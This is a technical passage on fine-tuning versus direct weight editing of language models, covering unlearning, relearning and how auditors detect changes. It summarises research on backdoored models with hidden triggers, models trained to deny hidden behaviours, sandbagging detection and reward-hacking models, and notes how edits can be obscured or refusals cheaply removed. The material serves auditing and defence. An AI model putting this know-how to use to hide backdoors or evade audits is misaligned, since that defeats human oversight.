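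Direct editing has the same weakness. *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (2026), a survey, cites evidence that facts deleted with ROME or MEMIT can still be recovered from the model's internal activity and by rephrasing questions. Ordinary test scores can miss this because, according to *Unlearning Isn't Deletion* (2025), small changes near the model's output can ruin its accuracy while leaving the underlying features intact.

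*Distance Is Not Enough* (Chen, Hsieh and colleagues, 2026) compares training with a direct edit that sets chosen weights to zero. The edit tends to zero weights whose inputs are much more active on the material to remove than on the material to keep. Later training on unrelated text should leave these weights at zero, because such text barely activates their inputs and gradient steps barely change weights whose inputs are inactive.

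The team tested this on Llama 3.2 1B with facts about invented authors. They then fine-tuned each model briefly on a mixture of removed and retained facts. The extraction score measures how much of the removed text an attacker can recover, so lower is better.

| Removal method | Extraction before relearning | Extraction after relearning | General usefulness before relearning |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
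| None needed (model never saw the facts) | 0.064 | 0.071 | 0.596 |
| Gradient ascent | 0.086 | 0.401 | 0.199 |
| NPO, a training method related to DPO | 0.126 | 0.331 | 0.487 |
| RMU, which trains the model to alter its internal activity | 0.105 | 0.742 | 0.561 |
| Zeroing weights, strong version | 0.055 | 0.104 | 0.384 |
| Zeroing weights, milder version | 0.099 | 0.201 | 0.494 |

The same fine-tuning taught the control model in the first row almost nothing, so most of what the others regained must have survived the removal. On this small model, the milder edit left the model as useful as NPO did, and the model regained less. On the three-billion-weight version, the edited model still regained less, but its usefulness was only 0.555, against 0.663 for NPO. A model pruned with an older method relearned more than the NPO model there, so zeroing weights is not enough unless they are the right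 ones.

The models had learned these facts in a separate round of fine-tuning, and Deeb and Roger warn that tests on such facts may overestimate how robust a removal is. A test on knowledge about cyberattacks in Qwen2.5 14B avoids this problem, though its relearning data contained none of the removed material. Relearning did not raise accuracy after the strong edit (42.9% before, 41.7% after), but it did after RMU, from 47.9% to 55.2%. The strong edit also cut the model's MMLU score from 78.8% to 66.8%.

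Removal therefore tends to suppress knowledge rather than erase it, whichever method the developer uses, and the more lasting removals so far damage the model more. Another option is to train a new model instead of keeping the old weights. *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning* (2025) trained a randomly initialised model to imitate one that had gone through a removal procedure. The new model behaved the same way but relearned the removed knowledge much more slowly, probably because it had not inherited the old model's weights.

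### Keeping a correction through several updates

A developer who needs a correction to last should store it as data and reapply it at every update. The record should contain the question, the right answer, several rewordings and some related facts that must stay the same. The developer can keep one copy of the model free of corrections, do all further training on that copy, and then apply the full list of current corrections to a second copy for release. Corrections then don't have to last through later training, and edits don't accumulate from one release to the next. To withdraw a correction, the developer deletes it from the list and rebuilds the release copy.

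This works with localised fine-tuning or with a batch editor such as MEMIT. A developer who has to train an already corrected model can mix the corrections into the new training data, or freeze the edited layers if there are only a few edits. Either way, the developer needs to test for the right answer after each update. Checking only that the old wrong answer is gone would miss cases like Windows Mobile, where the model gave a different wrong answer instead.

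A developer can also build the test into the training. Chen, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *Not Every Change Is Necessary*, first remove knowledge with direct edits, then train the model to behave like the original on everything else, rejecting any update that exceeds a fixed limit on the removed knowledge. When they removed the text of the Harry Potter books from Llama 2 7B, a score for overlap with the original text fell from 98.7 to 6.3, while MMLU accuracy fell only from 46.4% to 43.3%. The same kind of check could protect a correction during an update, though the team did not test this.

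None of this helps once other people have the weights. A company that fine-tunes a downloaded model may unknowingly erase earlier corrections, and anyone who wants the removed knowledge back can train the model to recover it.

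## What an auditor can learn about each kind of change

When a company changes a downloaded model and releases its own version, an auditor may want to know what the company meant to change, what procedure it used, which weights it altered and what effects the changes have. Knowing one of these isn't enough to know the others. For example, one ROME edit was meant to make GPT-2 XL say that the Space Needle is in Paris. The procedure was a formula, and it altered one matrix in layer 18. An auditor who knew all this still wouldn't know what the edited model will say about the Space Needle's height or architect.

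### The records each method leaves

A developer who keeps good records could hand the auditor the following:

| | Fine-tuning | Direct editing |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Intention | Specification, and instructions for whoever wrote the data | The fact or behaviour to change |
| Procedure | Dataset, loss, settings and training log | Formula, target value and the text sample behind C |
| Location | Weight difference, usually spread over many layers | Weight difference, usually in a few chosen matrices |
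| Effects | Tests of the changed model | Tests of the changed model |

The record of an edit is easier to check than the record of a fine-tuning run. An auditor who has the edit's record and the original weights can recompute a ROME edit and compare the result with the released model. Repeating a training run takes about as much compute as the first run, and small differences in hardware or software can produce slightly different weights, so a mismatch doesn't prove that the developer's record is false.

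Fine-tuning can leave a better record of intentions than direct weight editing. A specification such as Claude's constitution includes reasons, while the triple of subject, relation and object used to specify an edit only includes the new answer. But neither a specification nor a dataset is enough to show what the model learned, since training on examples that were all appropriate in their contexts has made models misbehave in other contexts. When a language model writes the edit, as in the experiments by Skianis and Likas, the record also includes its code and transcript.

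Outsiders often can't inspect a fine-tuning dataset, because the developer may keep it private or it may be too large for anyone to read. Researchers have therefore tried to work out what fine-tuning changed by studying the model itself.

### Training a model to describe its own fine-tuning

Goel, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Interpret Weight Differences in Language Models*, introduced Diff Interpretation Tuning (DIT), which makes a fine-tuned model answer questions about its own training. It has three steps:

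1. Take one original model and fine-tune thousands of copies, each with a known change.
2. Train a single LoRA adapter that works on all the copies. With the adapter attached, each copy should describe its own change correctly.
3. Attach the adapter to a new fine-tuned copy of the same original model and ask it the same question.

For their main test, the team made 4,760 copies, each of which brought up a particular topic only after a secret trigger. One copy, for example, brought up basketball only when the user's message began with a code starting with 432. The team trained the adapter on 4,660 copies and tested it on the other 100. A judge model scored each reported topic from 1 to 5 for similarity to the true one. On Qwen3-4B, DIT averaged 4.76, compared with 1.21 for asking the model directly what it had been trained on and 1.38 for guessing from its answers to 20 ordinary questions.

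The adapter did nearly as well (4.58 to 4.66) when the trigger was an invisible character, which had not appeared in its training data. It was trained on rank-one changes but also worked on changes of higher rank. It worked on full fine-tuning too, though less reliably on Qwen3-4B. A second adapter learned to state the headline behind each of 100 invented news stories and scored 4.22.

DIT failed in two ways that matter for audits. First, neither adapter worked on the other's task. The topic adapter scored 1.25 on news stories and the news adapter scored 1.22 on hidden topics, so an auditor would need to know roughly what kind of change to expect. Second, when Goel and colleagues trained adapters to report the three-digit trigger instead of the topic, the adapters got 0 of 100 right on each of five models, which is no better than guessing.

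The team suggests that triggers are harder to recover because the model would have to run its trigger detector backwards. They compare this to a program that prints "yes" only when a scrambled version of its input matches a stored value. A reader can see that the program might print "yes", but finding an input that works may be practically impossible.

Shenoy, Yang and colleagues (2026) extended the method to Llama 3.3 70B in *Introspection Adapters*. They trained on a wider range of implanted behaviours, including harmful role-play and habits that rarely appear, and added a round of DPO that favours accurate reports over invented ones. The resulting adapter worked on kinds of model it had not been trained on. One test used AuditBench, a set of 56 models trained to deny their hidden behaviours, such as promoting a country's interests. An AI investigator with the adapter found the behaviour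 59% of the time, compared with 53% with the next best tool. The investigator had ten guesses per model and needed only one to be correct.

The adapter also gave useful signs of covert training through a fine-tuning service. Nine models had learned to comply with encrypted harmful requests, although their training data looked harmless or unreadable. In 57.8% of cases, at least one of five guesses drawn from the adapter's reports identified the model's failure to refuse. The encryption never appeared in the reports.

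With the adapter, a model trained to exploit the biases of a reward model revealed 16 of 52 implanted behaviours in its answers, compared with 2 without it. But the answers never mentioned the goal behind all the behaviours, which was to get high reward scores, so an auditor would have learned about some of the behaviours without learning their cause.

False alarms are a larger practical problem. Shenoy and colleagues applied an adapter to two models that sandbag, or deliberately perform below their ability. Ten earlier detection methods had failed to identify these models reliably. The adapter reported some form of sandbagging in 33.0% of their responses, but also in 15.8% of responses from AuditBench models that don't sandbag. If one model in twenty sandbagged, a single such report would raise the probability that a given model sandbags from 5% to only about 10%. An auditor therefore has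 to test an adapter's report, for instance by giving the model a reason to do well and checking whether its scores rise.

### Traces of narrow training

A second way to read a change needs no adapter. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, ran the original and the fine-tuned model on 10,000 random pieces of web text. At each of the first five tokens, they took the difference between the two models' residual streams in the middle layer and averaged it over all the texts. The average difference pointed towards the subject of the fine-tuning, even though the web text was unrelated to it.

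Researchers have used two methods to interpret the difference in activity between the original and fine-tuned models. One method translates the difference into the words it most resembles. For a model trained on false baking advice, these included "Culinary". The other method adds a magnified copy of the difference to the fine-tuned model's activity as it generates text. With this addition, a model trained on risky financial advice wrote about high-growth stocks when asked for a joke about a barista and a quantum physicist.

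The team gave these results to an AI investigator and let it send five prompts to both models. It identified the broad subject of the training for 91% of 33 fine-tuned models. An investigator without the results did so for 39%, even with 50 prompts. Both were worse at describing the training in detail. The investigator with the results did this accurately for 30% of the models, and the other for 1%.

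The trace appears to be a form of overfitting. If every training document is about baking, the model can lower its loss by making text about baking more likely in every context. To test this, Minder and colleagues replaced the fine-tuned model's activity along the difference with the original model's activity. The loss on the training documents rose in all three models tested, and the loss on ordinary web text fell in two of them.

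This also explains when the method fails. When the team mixed in as many web pages as training documents, the investigator could no longer reliably identify the subject. Slocum and colleagues used the same proportion of web pages to implant false facts, for reasons unrelated to concealment. General chat training left little or no trace. The 91% figure therefore applies to narrow training without mixed data, and the subject of most commercial fine-tuning is probably harder to identify.

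### Recovering an unknown edit

Direct edits can also hide unwanted behaviour, so an auditor can't rely on the developer's description of an edit, just as they can't rely on a description of a dataset. But the formulas that make edits easy to compute also leave a regular pattern in the weights.

Sun, Luo and colleagues use this pattern in *Reverse-Engineering Model Editing on Language Models* (2026) to find the subjects of ROME, MEMIT and AlphaEdit edits. In a ROME edit, each row of the weight difference Δ is a multiple of C⁻¹k, so multiplying Δ by C gives rows that are multiples of the key k. In the earlier two-by-two example, the second row of the edit was (0.4, 1.6), and C had 4 and 1 on its diagonal. Their product is (1.6, 1.6), a multiple of the key (1, 1).

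A batch of 100 edits leaves up to 100 such directions, and the auditor can tell from the rank of Δ how many facts the developer changed. The auditor then runs a list of candidate names through the original model and ranks them by how closely their keys fit the recovered directions. In batches of 10 to 100 edits, this identified 93% to 100% of the edited subjects. The auditor must know which editing method the developer used and have a list that includes the edited subjects, but a rough estimate of C from 100 text samples is enough.

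Finding out what changed about a subject is harder. An edit makes the model unusually certain about one question, so Sun and colleagues compared the model's certainty before and after the edit on a list of possible questions. For MEMIT edits, the question they ranked first was the edited one 35% to 57% of the time on CounterFact and 4% to 40% on ZsRE. They then prompted the original model for the old answer. With 20 guesses per subject and batches of 100 edits, they recovered it for 74% to 81% of CounterFact edits and 42% to 65% of ZsRE edits.

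An auditor without the original weights can't compute Δ. Youssef and colleagues, who reverse ROME edits by deleting the largest pieces of the edited matrix, also found a way to read the new answer from that matrix alone. They made 600 edits and placed each edited matrix in the model in turn. They then trained some of the model's other weights so that it would output the edit's new answer when given a fixed string of meaningless tokens. On new edits made with ROME or a close variant, the output was right between 88.5% and 99.7% of the time, depending on the model. Accuracy stayed above 85% for types of fact missing from the 600 training edits.

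With other editors, accuracy was above 99% for MEND, 91% or 66% for MEMIT, depending on the model, and below 3% for AlphaEdit. Youssef and colleagues think AlphaEdit's edits are harder to read because it doesn't make the new answer as likely as ROME does. If they are right, the early stopping that improved edits in Gupta and colleagues' experiments may also make those edits harder to read.

It can be hard to tell even whether a matrix has been edited. In GPT-2 XL, ROME made the rows of the edited matrix much more alike, by a factor of more than 175 for one type of fact, so the matrix stood out from those in other layers. In Llama 3 8B, ROME did not significantly increase the similarity between rows. A more general test removes the largest pieces of a matrix one at a time and counts how many different continuations the model gives to unrelated text. In Llama 3 8B, edited matrices averaged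 1.84 continuations and unedited ones 1.36, but these are only averages, and an auditor judging a single matrix would often be unsure whether it had been edited.

How easily an auditor can reverse an unknown edit also depends on the editing method. Youssef and colleagues needed to delete at most fifteen pieces per matrix for ROME, but 2,162 for AlphaEdit in Llama 3 8B. That was more than half of each matrix's pieces, and deleting them restored only 64% of the original answers. *One Mask to Rule Them All* (2026) reports a weakness shared across editing methods. Edits strengthen the signal leaving the edited layer, and later attention layers give it too much weight, which suppresses the old fact without erasing it. A single mask that removes some of the edited weights could reverse edits made by several methods.

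Removing every edit is a poor option if most of them are legitimate corrections. *Selective Knowledge Edit Reversal via Gated Singular Vector Shrinkage* (2026) presents a method meant to reverse only chosen edits and keep the rest. The auditor still has to find out what each edit does in order to choose which ones to reverse.

### Auditing by reading raw numbers

Language models that can write weights may also be able to inspect them. In November 2026, Goworek and colleagues at the Alan Turing Institute gave GPT-6 Astra text files containing the weights of two small language models, with 190 million weights each, and told it that one was poisoned. The poisoned model produced gibberish whenever a certain keyword appeared. Astra could read and write files but could not run code or either model.

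When the team mixed the poisoned examples in throughout training, Astra picked the right model in 10 of 10 runs. When the team added them afterwards through further training, Astra was right in 7 of 10, which random guessing would match or beat about 17% of the time. In this second case, which is closer to ordinary fine-tuning, the clean and poisoned models differed only by small changes spread across all the weights, and Astra described them as related versions of one model.

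In the easier case, Astra found real evidence but misread it. It noticed that some very rare tokens had trained vectors in one model and untouched vectors in the other, and concluded that these tokens were the trigger. The gibberish output drew on the whole vocabulary, including rare tokens, so training on that output had probably changed their vectors. In the harder case, Astra mostly concluded, wrongly, that the model had learned to stop writing early.

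The team then tested pairs of LoRA adapters for Qwen3.5-0.8B. One adapter in each pair gave the model a harmless persona, such as a gloomy and reluctant helper, and the other made it lie or run a scam. Astra identified the malicious adapter in 23 of 32 cases. Guessing would do this well about 1% of the time, but the 32 cases reused the same four adapters, so they are weaker evidence of a general skill than 32 separate adapters would be. When the malicious behaviour appeared only after a keyword, Astra was right in 13 of 32 cases at one reasoning setting and 17 of 32 at a higher one, about what guessing would give. It did not find a trigger or describe the malicious behaviour in any of these tests.

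Access to code seems to make a large difference. In *How Much Weight Can Your LLM Bench?*, Moreira and Lumburovska (2026) gave agents a Python session and, on some tasks, let them run the model a limited number of times. The inspected models had 360 million to 1.7 billion weights. A score of 0 means the answer was no better than one given without seeing the weights, and 100 means it was perfect.

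| Task | GPT-6.1 Sol | Claude Opus 5.5 | Claude Sonnet 5.5 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Say which of two near-identical models has a backdoor | 97.0 | 64.0 | 31.5 |
| Name the trigger phrase | 84.8 | 49.6 | 12.2 |
| Say which of two models is sycophantic | 49.2 | 66.5 | 5.0 |
| Name the type and layer of a hidden edit, given three possible types | 83.8 | 64.6 | 61.2 |
| Describe an unknown hidden edit in words | 62.3 | 25.0 | 25.0 |

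These results qualify the Turing Institute's finding that triggers stayed hidden, though the two studies used different agents, models and triggers. An auditor can find a trigger phrase with code, at least in a small model that the auditor already knows has a backdoor. Each agent attempted each task once, and the scores for unknown edits come from only four tasks.

The hidden edits in this benchmark were mechanical, such as swapping two layers or rescaling a group of neurons. An agent can describe one correctly by saying what changed in the weights, without working out how the model's behaviour changed. The sycophancy scores are more relevant to an auditor worried about behaviour, and no agent scored above 66.5 on those.

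### Is a small edit easier to audit?

Supporters of direct editing argue that a change to one known matrix is easier to inspect than a change to billions of weights. They have a good argument when the edit is rank-one. Such an edit can be written as Δ = raᵀ, where r is a column and aᵀ is a row, and it changes the layer's output by (a·x)r for any input x. An auditor can therefore run millions of sentences through the model, compute a·x at every token and list the passages where the edit acts most strongly.

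Such a list would show, for instance, that an edit meant for the Space Needle also acts on other towers. It would miss an edit that responds only to a phrase that isn't in the auditor's text. The advantage also comes from the change being rank-one and limited to a single matrix. The same test would therefore work on rank-one fine-tuning of one matrix, but it would be much less useful for an edit to every layer.

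An auditor who knows where an edit acts still can't tell what it causes, because its effect depends on later layers. GPT-6.1 Sol raised a small model's accuracy at writing database queries from 34% to 97% by changing fewer than a thousand weights in one array. An auditor who found the altered array would know exactly where the change was, but couldn't tell from the location that it had anything to do with databases.

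An auditor usually has to run the model to find out what effects an edit has. Syed recovered the formula behind Astra's repair of Qwen3.5-0.8B by comparing weights, but it was only clear from tests with different token budgets that the edited model did badly when answers had to be short.

Knowing where a change is can even lead an auditor to explain it wrongly. In *Can an LLM Actually Reason and Program about Neural Network's Weights*, Claude Opus 5.5 read the weights of small image classifiers as plain text, with no tools. It did the arithmetic well, working out that one network had stopped after about three training steps, and it found the last-layer weights that separated vehicles from animals. When the researcher rearranged the outputs, it still found the right groups but misidentified every pair of classes it interpreted, because it used the class order it remembered from a famous dataset.

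In the same study, the model misidentified a network trained on satellite images as one trained on animal photographs. It labelled an output "frog" although a feature that favoured this output responded most strongly to trees. Running the network on a few images would easily catch these errors. An auditor who explains an edit from its weights likewise needs to check the explanation by running the edited model.

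### With and without the original weights

The table below lists the best results so far for each kind of access. The results come from different tasks, so comparing the columns doesn't show whether training or editing is easier to audit.

| Access | Change made by training | Change made by direct editing |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Original and changed weights | Broad subject found for 91% of 33 narrowly trained models | 93–100% of edited subjects picked from a list |
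| Changed weights only | Hidden behaviour found 59% of the time on AuditBench, using an adapter prepared for the same original model | New answer read from the weights for 88.5–99.7% of ROME-type edits, but under 3% of AlphaEdit edits |
| Outputs only | Broad subject found for 39% of the same 33 models | 43–96% of subjects found in batches of 100, using output probabilities before and after the edit |

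The original weights are most useful for finding edits that leave little trace, such as AlphaEdit's. Youssef and colleagues could barely recover these edits from the edited weights alone, but Sun and colleagues, who had both the original and edited weights, identified the edits' subjects as easily as they did for MEMIT.

An older version of the model is sometimes good enough for the comparison. When Minder and colleagues compared five fine-tuned chat models with versions that predated all chat training, their investigator did about as well as before, even though the difference now included all of that training. An older version is less likely to work for an edit, because identifying subjects relies on Δ containing the edit and little else. If the company also fine-tuned the model after editing it, Δ will contain both changes and may have full rank.

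An adapter has a related weakness when the original model is suspect. Shenoy and colleagues tested two hidden behaviours. The adapter revealed them in 22% and 26% of responses when they entered the model after the adapter's training, but in only 8% and 10% when they were already in the model used to prepare the adapter. So an auditor who starts from a tampered original can miss the tampering, whichever method the company used afterwards.

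### Disclosure and the rules on modified models

Publishing the weights before and after a change would let anyone run these checks. Sun and colleagues suggest that regulators could use their method to verify that an edit did only what the developer claimed. But the same method can expose information that an edit was meant to remove. If a developer edits out a private person's phone number and publishes both versions, an outsider can find the person's name in the difference between the weights, then ask the older model for the number. Finding no suspicious subjects also doesn't prove that an edit is harmless, because a developer can obscure the pattern, although obscuring it too much degrades the model.

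When a change removes private information, giving both versions of the model to a trusted auditor is therefore safer than publishing them. The developer can still tell the public which model it started from, which method it used and why, and how the changed model performed on tests. It can also publish a cryptographic hash, a short code computed from the weight file, so users can confirm that their model is the one the auditor examined.

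The European Union's AI Act requires companies that provide general-purpose models to document them. Under the European Commission's guidelines of July 2025, a company that modifies someone else's model takes on these duties if the modification significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The indicative threshold for such a change is that the modification uses more than a third of the computation that went into training the original. If the company can't find out or estimate how much computation the original took, the threshold is a third of 10²³ operations, or a third of 10²⁵ for models with systemic risk. A company above the threshold has to document only its own modification, including any new training data.

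A direct edit falls far below this threshold, and most fine-tuning falls below it too. A ROME edit takes about two seconds on one GPU, which at 10¹⁵ operations per second comes to 2 × 10¹⁵ operations. The lower of the two substitute figures is about 3.3 × 10²², more than 16 million times as much. Training takes roughly six operations per weight per token, so fine-tuning an eight-billion-weight model on ten million tokens uses about 5 × 10¹⁷ operations. The lower figure is still almost 70,000 times as much. Only large training runs reach the threshold, and nearly every change described so far, by either method, falls below it.

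The computation figure is only indicative, so the Commission could still treat a change that takes little computation as significant. Removing a model's refusals, for example, takes very little with either method and could raise the model's risks considerably. A regulator couldn't spot such a change from the amount of computation used, so someone would have to find it by testing the model.
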